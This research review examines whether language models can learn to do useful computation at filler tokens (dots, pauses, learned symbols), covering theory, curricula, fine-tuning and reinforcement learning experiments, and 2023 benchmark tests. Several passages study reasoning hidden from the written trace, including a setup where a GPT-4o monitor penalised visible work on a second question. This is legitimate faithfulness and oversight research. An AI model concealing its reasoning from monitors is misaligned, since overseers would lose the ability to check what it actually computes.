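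Pfau and colleagues also didn't try a curriculum, which would start with short lists and gradually lengthen them. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a curriculum for parity that adds one extra token in each phase. In one phase, the model learns to predict the parity of the first *k* bits from the newest token, and in the next phase it combines that token with one more bit. Training doesn't prescribe what the extra tokens contain, yet this worked substantially better than a curriculum that only changed the data. The result shows that a series of easier final answers can sometimes replace written intermediate steps. It doesn't show that a curriculum would teach a model to use filler, because these tokens, unlike dots, carry results forward from one to the next.

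An earlier method also worked without targets for the intermediate results. *Think before you speak* inserted pause tokens at random places in ordinary text during pretraining and excluded predictions of the pauses from the loss. London and Kanade note that the resulting models improved on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of math word problems. But ordinary text provides a meaningful next word after almost every group of pauses, while a dots-only 3SUM sequence provides a single True or False at the end. A lack of intermediate targets may therefore matter much less when there are many informative final targets.

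Pfau and colleagues expected the much larger language models of the time to benefit from filler too if trained on parallelizable demonstrations, but they didn't test this by training any.

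## Why is learning to use filler tokens hard?

Models trained on pair sums learned to solve 3SUM with dots, so weights that do this exist. But models trained on dots alone stalled at about 71 percent accuracy, and eight of the nine trained on adaptive chains did no better than models without filler. Pfau and colleagues say the solution is hard to find because dots can't have informative targets and because written reasoning usually demonstrates serial methods, which don't fit a row of dots. The dots are also identical, so the model has to learn to do a different part of the computation at each one.

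### One label for a whole row of dots

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a computation should change when the only feedback is on the final result. In a dots-only 3SUM sequence with 14 tuples, the only feedback on what the model computes over the 184 dots is a single True or False label.

The feedback reaches the dots through attention, so the less the answer position attends to a dot, the weaker the correction to what that dot computes. Before training, attention is spread almost evenly, and with about 200 positions each dot gets roughly 0.5% of it.

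A dot that correctly adds two tuples, A and B, also doesn't help by itself. The next layer must search the list for the tuple that completes the sum, and the answer position must then read the result. Until all three parts exist in some rough form, improving one of them barely changes the loss. Even a fully working dot rarely helps. If exactly one triple in the list sums to zero, it contains only 3 of the 91 pairs, so a dot that handles one pair detects the match in about 3 percent of such lists.

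The feedback becomes more useful once many dots work. Each matching triple can be found through any of its three pairs, so a model that handled a random half of the pairs would find about seven in eight matches. Learning 3SUM should therefore be hardest at the start, when few dots work. Pfau and colleagues don't report what the dots held in the failed runs, so this explanation for the plateau at 71 percent is plausible but untested.

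### A task with no partial credit

Theorists have studied credit assignment mostly on a harder task, hidden-subset parity. In a small version, each input is a string of 20 random bits, and the label indicates whether 10 of them contain an odd or even number of ones. The same 10 positions determine the label in every example, but the model has to learn which of the 184,756 possible sets they are.

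Getting most of the positions right doesn't improve a model's accuracy. If it has nine of the ten positions right and one wrong, its answer is correct only when the bit it left out equals the bit it wrongly included. This happens half the time, which is no better than if all ten positions were wrong.

The gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights, is almost as uninformative. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on an earlier theorem about this by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Let *N* be the number of subsets that could be the right one, and let *G* be a bound on the typical size of the gradient of the model's output. Then, whatever the current weights:

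average squared size of the part of the gradient that depends on the right subset ≤ *G*² / *N*

With 184,756 subsets, the informative part is at most about 1/430 of *G*. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, it is less than a billionth of *G*, and ordinary rounding errors can obscure it.

Intermediate labels make this much easier. Suppose the data also include the parity of the first two hidden bits, then of the first three, and so on. The first of these labels depends on only two bits, which leaves 190 possible pairs. Each later label combines the previous parity with one new bit, so it is again a two-bit problem. There are 18 candidates for the third hidden bit, 17 for the fourth, and so on down to 11 for the last. A learner that knew this structure would have to check at most 306 candidates in total, and could use each label to confirm a correct choice immediately.

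### Identical dots have to do different work

The dots' different positions allow them to compute different things. Early in training, however, attention is nearly uniform, so each dot holds roughly the same average of everything before it. Dots that hold the same information tend to receive similar gradients, so they can remain alike for a long time.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this problem arises in a simplified transformer that computes hidden parity. Under uniform attention, each position averages many random bits, coded as +1 and −1, giving a result close to 0. The feedforward part maps all these averages to nearly the same output, −1. This makes it hard to tell positions apart using the gradient in later layers, because for *n* input bits the useful signal is of order 1/*n*², while the noise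 is at least of order 1/*n*.

On 3SUM, the dots can find almost every matching triple without covering every pair. If each of the 184 dots were randomly assigned one of the 91 pairs and kept it for every list, together they would cover about 87 percent of the pairs. Any of the three pairs in a matching triple can reveal the match, so the dots would miss only about 0.2 percent of these triples. Training could therefore settle on any of a vast number of assignments. The hard part is getting each dot to specialize in a pair at all. The written pair sums encourage this by giving neighbouring positions different targets.

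### Steps that need an earlier result

When a model trains on written reasoning, it reads the correct earlier steps as part of its input, a practice called teacher forcing. On a chain of running parities, the model learns to combine the last parity in the text with the next hidden bit. If dots replace the chain, the model can no longer read the last parity, which the operation needs as an input. Adding two tuples doesn't have this problem, because both are still in the list.

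An earlier dot could hold the missing parity, but filler adds no depth, so a four-layer model would run out of layers before finishing the nine sequential steps needed to compute running parities over ten bits. The model could instead combine the bits in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, finishing in four rounds. But a chain of running parities provides no targets for most of these groups, so the model would have to learn this grouping by itself.

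Models can sometimes learn to do without written reasoning steps even when each step depends on the one before. On tasks that track a changing state over 15 to 25 steps, *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that four-layer models failed when trained only on final answers but succeeded when training gradually removed the written steps. It also reports that even one-layer models can succeed this way.

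### What written intermediate labels can achieve

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave what they describe as the first proof that intermediate labels let a neural network learn a problem that is unlearnable without them. Their main example is the parity of *d*/2 hidden bits out of *d*. The intermediate labels are the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer.

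The proof concerns a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. The number of training steps it needs grows polynomially with *d* when the labels are provided, but exponentially without them if training uses the full gradient over all the data. The labels help because each depends on only two earlier values, while the final answer depends on *d*/2 bits.

During training the network reads correct earlier steps, but at test time it reads the steps it generated itself. Wies and colleagues show that the error rate on the final answer is then at most the sum of the error rates on the individual steps, so a network that is accurate enough at each step will get most final answers right.

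They also tested transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model. These models easily learned the task on 32-bit inputs when trained with intermediate labels, but without the labels they had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. The researchers counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 60 percent. This low threshold makes little difference, because models that reached it soon became almost perfect.

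Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. One weight update is enough if the number of examples grows slightly faster than *d*² and the model reads the correct earlier steps. With bits coded as +1 and −1, each step's label always equals the product of its two inputs but has almost no correlation with the product of any unrelated pair. The gradient therefore identifies the two relevant positions.

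Their experiments with 32 hidden bits out of 64 compared several kinds of training:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Final label only, with the model's own intermediate outputs fed back to it | No learning, and attention stayed nearly uniform |
| Labels for every step, with the model's own outputs fed back | Lower error on the steps, but no improvement on the final answer |
| Labels for every step, with the correct earlier steps as input | Solved |
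| Labels for every step, with the model's own outputs and a filter that blocks later steps until earlier ones work | Solved |

The second row shows that dense supervision isn't always enough. The model had a target at every step, but mistakes in early steps corrupted the input to later ones.

The positive results by Wies and colleagues and by Kim and Suzuki apply to filler only by analogy, because their models produce intermediate results and read them back. These findings help explain why a model can learn written pair sums much more easily than an unexplained True or False, but they don't show that the skill will transfer to dots.

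### A proof that covers padding

Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn hidden parity even when padding replaces every written step by the end of training. They use positions filled with zeros, which carry no information about the problem and so serve as filler. Training starts with the full chain of thought and blanks out one level of it at a time. With eight hidden bits, it has three stages:

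| Stage | Four parities of two bits | Two parities of four bits | What the model newly learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written | Written | Layer 1 computes the parities of two bits |
| 2 | Zeros | Written | Layer 2 computes the parities of four bits |
| 3 | Zeros | Zeros | Layer 3 computes the final answer |

By the time stage 2 removes the parities of two bits from the input, layer 1 has learned to compute them at the blank positions, so layer 2 can read them there as it would have read the written values.

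The theorem covers the parity of *k* hidden bits out of *n*, where *k* is a power of two and grows in proportion to *n*. The model has log₂ *k* layers. Each training stage makes a single update to the weights, using a fresh set of examples whose number grows slightly faster than *n*². For large enough *n*, the trained model gives the correct parity in one pass, with all the intermediate positions blank, with very high probability and negligible numerical error.

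To prove this, Huang and colleagues fix most of the network. Training changes only the attention weights, which depend on position and not on content. A fixed function multiplies the two bits that attention brings together. Each position has its own distinct code, a mask lets it read only from lower levels of the calculation, and preset gates determine which layer writes to it. The model still has to learn which two earlier positions to combine at each point, but not how to divide the levels of the calculation among its layers and positions.

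The researchers also trained a four-layer model of this kind on 16 hidden bits out of 30, which could be any of about 145 million subsets. The loss jumped each time they blanked out another level, then quickly fell again. After 2,000 training steps, the model was 100 percent accurate. This curriculum worked, but they report no run without padding, so we can't tell how much the blank positions contributed.

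The theorem doesn't directly explain the success on 3SUM either, because Pfau and colleagues trained all the weights of an ordinary transformer and mixed written chains with dots from the beginning rather than in stages. But both methods gave the model targets for the intermediate results at the same positions that later held filler.

### Functions that depend on every bit

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies the solutions instead of the training signal. It measures a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. The parity of a string of *n* bits has average sensitivity *n*, because flipping any bit changes the answer, while the average sensitivity of the string's majority value grows only like √*n*.

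Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on very long inputs, and its vectors are large relative to its depth, then tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its answers. Such solutions are sharp, isolated points in weight space, which would make them hard to reach by training. In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness increased with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for simpler functions. When the model wrote out running parities, sharpness stayed low even at a length of about 300, since each written step depends on only two values.

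Filler probably doesn't make learning easier in the same way, because the model still has to compute the whole function in a single pass, and the answer is just as sensitive to the input as it is without filler. This fits London and Kanade's finding that filler didn't help models learn parity from final answers alone. The threshold labels that made learning possible are much less sensitive to the input than parity is.

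However, this extrapolates from a theorem that doesn't deal with filler. Hahn and Rofin analyze encoders, in which every position can attend to the entire input, and they describe the loss around a solution, not the course of training. Sensitivity also seems a poor explanation for the difficulty of 3SUM, because in a list of 14 random three-digit tuples with no match, replacing one creates a match only about 7 or 8 percent of the time.

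### Do the proofs show that dense supervision is necessary?

The closest result for hidden parity is a negative theorem by Kim and Suzuki. It limits how quickly a model can do better than a constant guess if it learns only from final labels, through slightly inaccurate gradients averaged over the examples. The theorem covers any model whose output varies smoothly with its weights and whose gradients don't grow too fast, including transformers with filler tokens that meet these conditions.

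The strength of this limit depends on the amount of data. With exponentially many examples, no polynomial number of training steps is enough. With slightly more than *d*¹¹ examples, the theorem shows only that the number of steps must exceed a small power of *d*. Huang and colleagues summarize the result as ruling out any iterative method that uses polynomially many examples and steps, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. The proof also assumes that the gradient errors can be as misleading as possible.

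The final labels contain enough information to find the hidden bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, can find them from a number of examples proportional to *d* by comparing the examples with one another. Kim and Suzuki note that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small samples of the data, can in principle solve parity efficiently too. According to Wies and colleagues, this requires complex, specially chosen starting weights. The negative theorem therefore limits a common kind of training but doesn't rule out every use of final labels.

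Wies and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are problems that no efficient algorithm can learn from final labels alone but that a recurrent network can learn with intermediate labels. Adding filler tokens doesn't remove this limit. The proof doesn't show which practical tasks are among these problems.

None of these proofs shows that 3SUM requires dense supervision. The gradient bound is strong because the target could be any of a huge number of subsets. 3SUM has one fixed rule, so *N* is 1 and the bound is uninformative. The evidence that final labels are not enough for 3SUM comes from the three dots-only runs.

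Even for parity, showing that final labels are insufficient doesn't show that every step needs a label. Wies and colleagues used a number of intermediate labels proportional to *d*, and left open whether a small, fixed number could give a similar advantage. Brauer and colleagues measured gains from filler in large language models without training them to use it, which is evidence that such training isn't always necessary. But those models had learned from vast amounts of text that may well have included written intermediate steps, so their gains don't show that a model can learn to use filler from final answers alone.

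## Can fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or gradual removal of reasoning teach it?

Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler by rewarding only its final answers, but after training the model gained nothing measurable from filler. They chose this model because it had room to improve: before training, it gained from filler in only a narrow range of settings. Other researchers start with written reasoning and remove or replace it in stages. Their models often learn to answer well without writing out the steps, but the researchers usually don't put filler in their place.

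### Rewarding only the final answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Baherwani and colleagues trained the model on products of two four-digit numbers in one run and on expressions with five to seven arithmetic operations in another. The model attempted each multiplication problem 32 times, each time writing filler and then an answer. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0.

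The prompt offered 17 types of filler, including counting, animal names, digits of pi and dots, and included ten solved examples with randomly chosen types. It also explicitly allowed the model to encode its reasoning in its choice and ordering of tokens. If the model had chosen different sequences for different problems, the tokens could have carried information and would no longer have been filler in the strict sense.

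The score for each attempt depended on how the other attempts at the same problem had gone:

score = (reward − average reward) / average reward

If 8 of the 32 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 3 and each wrong one scores −1. If 24 are correct, each correct attempt scores only 1/3. Rare successes therefore have the largest effect on the weights. When all 32 attempts had the same result, the problem gave no training signal, so the researchers replaced it.

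These scores applied only to the tokens from "Answer:" onward, not to the filler. Training could still change what the model computed at the filler positions, but the only feedback was whether the final answer was right, as with the small models trained on dots alone.

On multiplication, after only about 30 training steps, the model mostly wrote words from the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie), colors and fruits. On the arithmetic expressions, what it mostly wrote was still changing late in training. It also invented sequences, such as lists of cities and shapes.

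These preferences barely improved accuracy. On multiplication, self-generated filler raised pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is correct, by 1.07 percentage points over sampling without filler. Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, hardly improved, and the gain on arithmetic expressions was not substantially larger. Baherwani and colleagues note that more varied attempts alone could explain this pattern, since eight different guesses are more likely to include the right answer than eight similar ones. They also speculate that the model explores several candidate answers internally, but have no direct evidence for this.

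The model's preferences may not reflect which fillers were useful. Filler tokens had a score of zero, so training never directly increased the probability of a filler that had preceded correct answers. The preferences could be a side effect of weight changes that improved the answers. On multiplication, NATO words raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training. After 114 training steps, the model had come to favor them, but they lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. At that point, counting and dots helped most, raising accuracy by 2.0 and 1.7 points.

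A larger test used 10,000 problems and random numbers as filler. After reinforcement learning, the model answered 73.62 percent correctly with prefilled filler, 73.30 percent with filler it generated itself, and 73.19 percent with none. The larger gain over no filler, 0.43 points, is 0.7 standard errors. A gain of about 1.2 points would have been clear in a test of this size, but a smaller one remains possible. Baherwani and colleagues report no equally large test with counting or dots as filler.

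Training did raise the model's accuracy without filler, from 42.0 to 66.5 percent when the prompt contained no solved examples. But the untrained model already reached about 70 percent when given ten solved examples, so much of this improvement may have come from learning the answer format.

### Imitating a model that benefits from filler

Baherwani and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. The examples contained filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that gains from filler without special training. The researchers varied three parts of the procedure:

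- The filler was either counting from 1 to 100 or a row of dots.
- The loss covered either the whole output or only the answer.
- The data included either all the arithmetic problems or only those that Opus 4.5 had solved with filler.

Every version made Qwen3-235B more accurate, but it did equally well without filler, so none showed a benefit from the filler. The paper doesn't give the accuracies for these runs, so we can't tell how large a benefit they could have missed.

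Baherwani and colleagues had expected this, because the useful computation happens in Opus 4.5's vectors and does not appear in the tokens. A model can learn to count to 100 perfectly without learning what another model calculates while counting. The small models trained on 3SUM had more to imitate, because their training data included the intermediate results, the pair sums.

The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning could teach the model to work on one problem while writing about another. The model received two GSM8K questions, wrote reasoning for each, and earned its main reward for the second answer. In one version, GPT-4o checked the first piece of reasoning for work on the second question, and any it found lowered the reward. Accuracy on the second question reached 96.5 percent. It fell to 94.4 percent when the researchers removed the first piece of reasoning, but putting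 a single random token in its place fully restored accuracy, so the content of that reasoning wasn't helping with the second question.

In another version, the reward fell as the second piece of reasoning took up a larger share of the text. The model then lengthened the first piece and, as before, removing that piece did not harm the second answer.

### Removing written reasoning a few tokens at a time

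Training can provide targets for intermediate results even if the final model never writes them. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models to write full chains of thought, then removed tokens from the start of the chain as training continued. In their example, 12 × 34 breaks down into 48 + 360 = 408. The model reads and writes every number with its last digit first.

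| Stage | Text between "2 1 × 4 3 =" and the answer "8 0 4" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 |
| 6 | Nothing |

At each stage of gradual removal, the model has to compute the missing reasoning steps internally, while the remaining steps still provide training targets. By the end, the answer is the only target left, but the model already has weights that perform most of the calculation.

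Deng and colleagues used this method to train GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99 percent accuracy and no written steps. The full written reasoning for this task is 246 tokens long. The same model trained only on answers scored 0 percent on nine-digit numbers and 29 percent on four-digit numbers. On GSM8K, gradual removal raised the accuracy of the larger Mistral 7B from 38 to 51 percent, compared with 68 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, improved from 28 to 31 percent.

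The training is also fragile. In the main experiments, the researchers removed eight tokens per epoch. When they removed sixteen, training on seven-digit multiplication failed to converge. In two runs that differed only in random seed, one model learned nine-digit multiplication and the other didn't.

Gradually removing the reasoning doesn't teach the model to use filler tokens, because the removed tokens leave no positions behind. The model has to compute at the question and answer tokens. It can still use more than one pass through its layers, since it writes the product one digit at a time and each digit can build on the ones before it.

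One comparison does suggest that extra positions could help. Removing tokens from the end of the chain worked much worse than removing them from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the early steps over all the question's tokens, while the late steps have to fit into the few positions just before the answer. Filler tokens before the answer would provide more room, and they suggest combining their method with filler. Huang and colleagues did something similar in their proof for hidden parity, replacing the removed steps with padding.

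### Putting pause tokens where the reasoning was

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) compares several replacements for the removed reasoning steps. Its main method, Coconut, uses "continuous thoughts". After the question, the model's last-layer vector goes back into the first layer as the next input without becoming a token. Each continuous thought adds another pass through all the layers, which filler can't do. For comparison, the researchers replaced the thoughts with a repeated pause token, which is true filler.

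Take one of their GSM8K examples. John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, and he pays $100 to have it cut again when it reaches 4 inches. The written solution for his yearly cost has four steps:

1. 4 − 2 = 2
2. 2 / 0.5 = 4
3. 12 / 4 = 3
4. 100 × 3 = 300

In the first stage of removal, two pauses or two continuous thoughts replace step 1. These positions have no targets, but the model still has to write step 2, which uses the difference of 2 from step 1. The loss on step 2 therefore favors weights that calculate this difference earlier. Later stages replace more steps, until six pauses or thoughts separate the question from the answer.

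The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 on GSM8K after different kinds of training.

| Training | Between question and answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Nothing | 16.5% |
| Answers only | Pause tokens | 16.4% |
| Answers only | Continuous thoughts | 14.4% |
| Staged removal of reasoning | Nothing | 21.6% |
| Staged removal of reasoning | Pause tokens | 24.1% |
| Staged removal of reasoning | Continuous thoughts | 34.1% |
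| Full written reasoning | Written reasoning | 42.9% |

Pause tokens added nothing when the model was trained only on answers. When training removed the reasoning in stages, they added 2.5 points over the same schedule without any tokens. This is some of the best evidence that training can teach a pretrained language model to use filler on ordinary word problems. The reported uncertainties are 0.7 points or less, so the gain is probably real, but it comes from comparing separately trained models. The gain is also smaller than the effect of the removal schedule. Hao and colleagues cite 30.0 percent for Deng and colleagues' more gradual method, which leaves no extra tokens.

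On two artificial logic tasks, gradually removing the written reasoning steps worked almost equally well whether pauses, continuous thoughts or nothing replaced them. On ProsQA, which asks the model to find a path through a network of statements, models scored 96.6 percent with pauses and 95.5 percent with nothing, a difference within the reported uncertainty. Models trained only on answers scored about 76 percent with or without pauses. Training on written steps therefore helped much more on this task than adding extra positions did.

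GPT-2 can reach 34.1 percent with six continuous thoughts, so some weights make good use of them. Training on answers alone reached only 14.4 percent with the same architecture, even though continuous thoughts give the model more computing power than filler does. The failure therefore came from training rather than from a limit on what the architecture can express.

### Adding a target for every hidden step

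Staged removal gives the hidden steps only indirect supervision, through the written steps that remain. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, added direct supervision to Coconut. During training, a second network called a decoder receives one continuous thought at a time and has to write out the corresponding reasoning step. If the first thought stands for "4 − 2 = 2", the decoder must be able to produce that text from the thought's vector alone. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

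total loss = *a* × (loss on the decoded steps) + *b* × (loss on the final answer)

After training, the researchers discard the decoder, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

The extra targets made training more stable and raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.6 percent with ordinary Coconut to 44.8 percent, slightly above the 42.7 percent for written reasoning in the same experiments. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of thought vectors in ordinary Coconut to five, accuracy collapsed to 12.5 percent. Most of the vectors encoded numbers but not the operations between them. The vectors had also become nearly alike, a problem similar to that of using a row of identical dots.

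Wei and colleagues describe Coconut as supervising only the answer, but its earlier training stages also supervise the remaining written steps. They are therefore comparing partial with full supervision of the steps. The benefit of adding their decoder also depends on how much guidance a method already has. CODI, which trains hidden reasoning to match written reasoning as a whole, improved by only 0.6 points on GPT-2.

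Continuous thoughts differ from filler tokens because each one carries a result back into the first layer. The decoder doesn't need this feedback, so it could in principle be applied to the vectors at a row of dots. That would give filler positions direct training targets on ordinary reasoning problems, much as London and Kanade's threshold labels did for parity.

### Replacing words with learned symbols

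Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, replaced written reasoning with up to 128 tokens from a set of 64 new, initially meaningless symbols. Each round of their warm-up training has two parts. In the first, the model reads a question, its written solution, a row of symbols and the answer. The symbols can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so the solution can affect the answer only through the vectors at the symbols. In the second, the model generates symbols from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer.

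The symbols are random in the first round, so they are close to filler. From then on the model chooses them itself. After three rounds, reinforcement learning refines its choices, with a separate language model grading each response from 0 to 10.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems. The token counts include pauses or symbols as well as the response.

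| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Fine-tuning with pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Symbols, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Symbols, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
| Symbols, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written reasoning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

With both stages of training, the symbols came within two points of written reasoning while using less than a tenth of the tokens. Unlike filler, each symbol can carry information and start a new pass through the layers, because the model picks the symbols one at a time and reads each back in. When the researchers shuffled the symbols before the model answered, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, whereas shuffling a row of identical dots would change nothing. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several facts, performance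 after warm-up rose almost steadily as the set of available symbols grew from 1 to 64. With only one symbol available, the row is nearly filler, since the model can vary only its length.

Reinforcement learning without the warm-up used no written solutions, yet the model came close to the untrained model's accuracy with about a tenth of the tokens. The symbols may have contributed nothing to this result, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but no symbols. The grader also judged the whole response for qualities such as clarity and accuracy, which gives more information than a right-or-wrong label.

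The result for pause tokens is equally hard to interpret. Ramji and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with pauses is ineffective because the fine-tuned model scored below the untrained one. But the untrained model wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, while the fine-tuned model wrote only about 14 tokens besides its 128 pauses, so they were comparing pauses with written reasoning. To measure the benefit of pauses, they would have needed a model that answered just as briefly without them.

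A model that produces shorter traces may still write out some of its reasoning. On AIME 2025, a harder math competition, the model trained with symbols produced an average of 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of them could be symbols, so over 3,300 were ordinary text, which could contain reasoning.

### Pretraining with pause tokens

Pause tokens seem to help more when pretraining includes them, as in *Think before you speak*. Hao and colleagues write that this pretraining improved performance on a variety of tasks, especially when fine-tuning also used pauses. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave GPT-2 no benefit on GSM8K in Hao and colleagues' own experiments, and Ramji and colleagues cite earlier work that also found it ineffective. Pretraining with pauses also trains the model to predict the ordinary words of the text, so the supervision isn't limited to answers.

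### Has training on answers alone ever worked?

None of these experiments shows a model learning to use filler from answer labels alone. They tested models ranging from GPT-2 to one with 235 billion parameters, using both supervised and reinforcement learning. Given these results and the failures on 3SUM and parity, adding filler to ordinary question-and-answer training is unlikely to be enough to teach a model to use it.

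However, the language models were tested on tasks where filler might not have helped much even with perfect training. Each step of a GSM8K solution often depends on the one before, so a model needs depth more than extra positions. Staged removal gave GPT-2 much better guidance than answers alone, but pauses still added only 2.5 points. Four-digit multiplication has many partial products that a model can calculate in parallel, but Qwen3-235B already solved about 70 percent of the problems without filler. Nobody knows how much the best use of filler could have improved that score.

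A stronger test would train a large model on a parallel task that it can't solve in a single pass, once with answers alone and once with the mixture of written intermediate results and dots that worked on 3SUM. If the model learned to use filler only with the mixture, its failure with answers alone would point to the missing supervision. Baherwani and colleagues didn't train on such a mixture, so we can't tell from their failed runs whether Qwen3-235B lacked the right training targets or had little to gain from filler on these problems.

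## What did the tests of 2023 find, and what could they show?

Two sets of tests in 2023 measured whether filler helped large language models that had no known training to use it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found no gain on any of eight benchmarks. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) found none for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, but GPT-4 improved by about 10 percentage points on one set of math problems. A model that can use filler may still show no gain if the task offers nothing to compute in parallel, the prompt confuses the model, or the test has too few questions to detect a small gain.

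### Dots in place of written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reaches its answers. They used filler to check whether the model was doing useful work that didn't appear in the text. Jason Wei and colleagues had run a similar test in their 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, and Lanham and colleagues extended it to more tasks and many lengths of filler.

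Their model had 175 billion parameters and had been trained further to act as a helpful assistant. For each question, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences. They replaced the chain with copies of a single token consisting of a space followed by three periods. They varied the number of copies in steps of five, from zero to the length of the longest of the 100 chains. The table shows the eight multiple-choice benchmarks and how much written reasoning helped on each.

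| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Gain from CoT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 15.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Factual questions that invite misconceptions | 59% | 63% | 4.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 3.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary-school science | 82% | 84% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 88% | 90% | 2.3 |
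| LogiQA | Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 1.0 |
| ARC Easy | Easier grade-school science | 96% | 96% | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |

Filler didn't raise accuracy on any of the benchmarks. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly as the rows of dots got longer, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

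The clearest evidence comes from AQuA, where written reasoning added 15 points and dots added nothing. Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether extra computation alone explained why written reasoning helped this model, and this result shows that it doesn't. It is harder to tell whether dots add a point or two, because the text of the paper gives no question counts or error bars for the filler test.

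The baseline also contained a kind of filler. Even with no dots, the prompt format put about twenty fixed words between the question and the answer, including a request for the single most likely choice. A model that needed only a few extra positions would already have had them.

### Counting before the answer

Sachan ran similar experiments at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, but had the models write the filler themselves. Each prompt contained three solved examples. One prompt asked the model to count to 10 before giving the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One of its examples showed 128 and 352, then the numbers from 1 to 10, then the answer, 32. Other prompts asked for the first letters of the alphabet. Sachan also tried repeated dots and stock phrases such as "Certainly, I can assist you with that", but dropped both after poor early results.

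| Model | Task | Effect of filler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K word problems | Gain of about 10 points |
| GPT-4 | Adding 10 to 15 numbers | Noisy, at most a weak gain |
| GPT-4 | Greatest common divisor | Noisy, no clear trend |
| GPT-4 | Next term of a quadratic sequence | None |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 | Some of the same four tasks | None |
| GPT-3 models of several sizes | 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which often require several reasoning steps | None |

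The title includes "mostly" because of GPT-4. Its gain on GSM8K was highly statistically significant, and Sachan saw similar results with a slightly different prompt, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that extra parallel computation caused the gain. Of the four math tasks, finding the greatest common divisor has the most obvious parallel solution. Each filler position could test one possible divisor, and a later layer could pick the largest that divides both numbers. But GPT-4 showed no clear gain on this task, and gained most on word problems, which Sachan considered mainly sequential. The filler may have been too short for the divisor method, since the whole alphabet takes only 29 tokens and finding the greatest common divisor of 128 and 352 this way would mean testing 128 candidates.

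A commenter on the post suggested that GPT-4 might instead have improved because unusual text moved it away from habits that hurt its math, which it had learned in training on human feedback. Sachan doubted this because GPT-3.5 had received the same kind of training and showed no gain.

The null results for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 are weaker evidence than the one for GPT-3. Both models often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number when counting to 20, and Sachan published no figures for either model. For GPT-3, Sachan measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, which can reveal improvements too small to change the model's answer.

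### Why a model might show no gain

The 2023 models may not have learned to use filler tokens, just as small transformers didn't learn to use them on 3SUM without special training data. GPT-4 may have been an exception.

The choice of tasks could also explain much of the result. On Lanham and colleagues' benchmarks, written reasoning added more than 5 points only on AQuA. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which combines results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, similarly finds that written reasoning helps mainly with math and logic. On MMLU, it makes almost no difference unless the question or the response contains an equals sign. If a model misses a science question because it doesn't know a fact, extra computation over words or dots is unlikely to help.

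Where reasoning helps, the steps often depend on one another, which limits what filler can add. Sachan later wrote that choosing BIG-Bench Hard was probably a mistake for this reason. None of the 2023 tests used a task like 3SUM, where filler has been shown to help.

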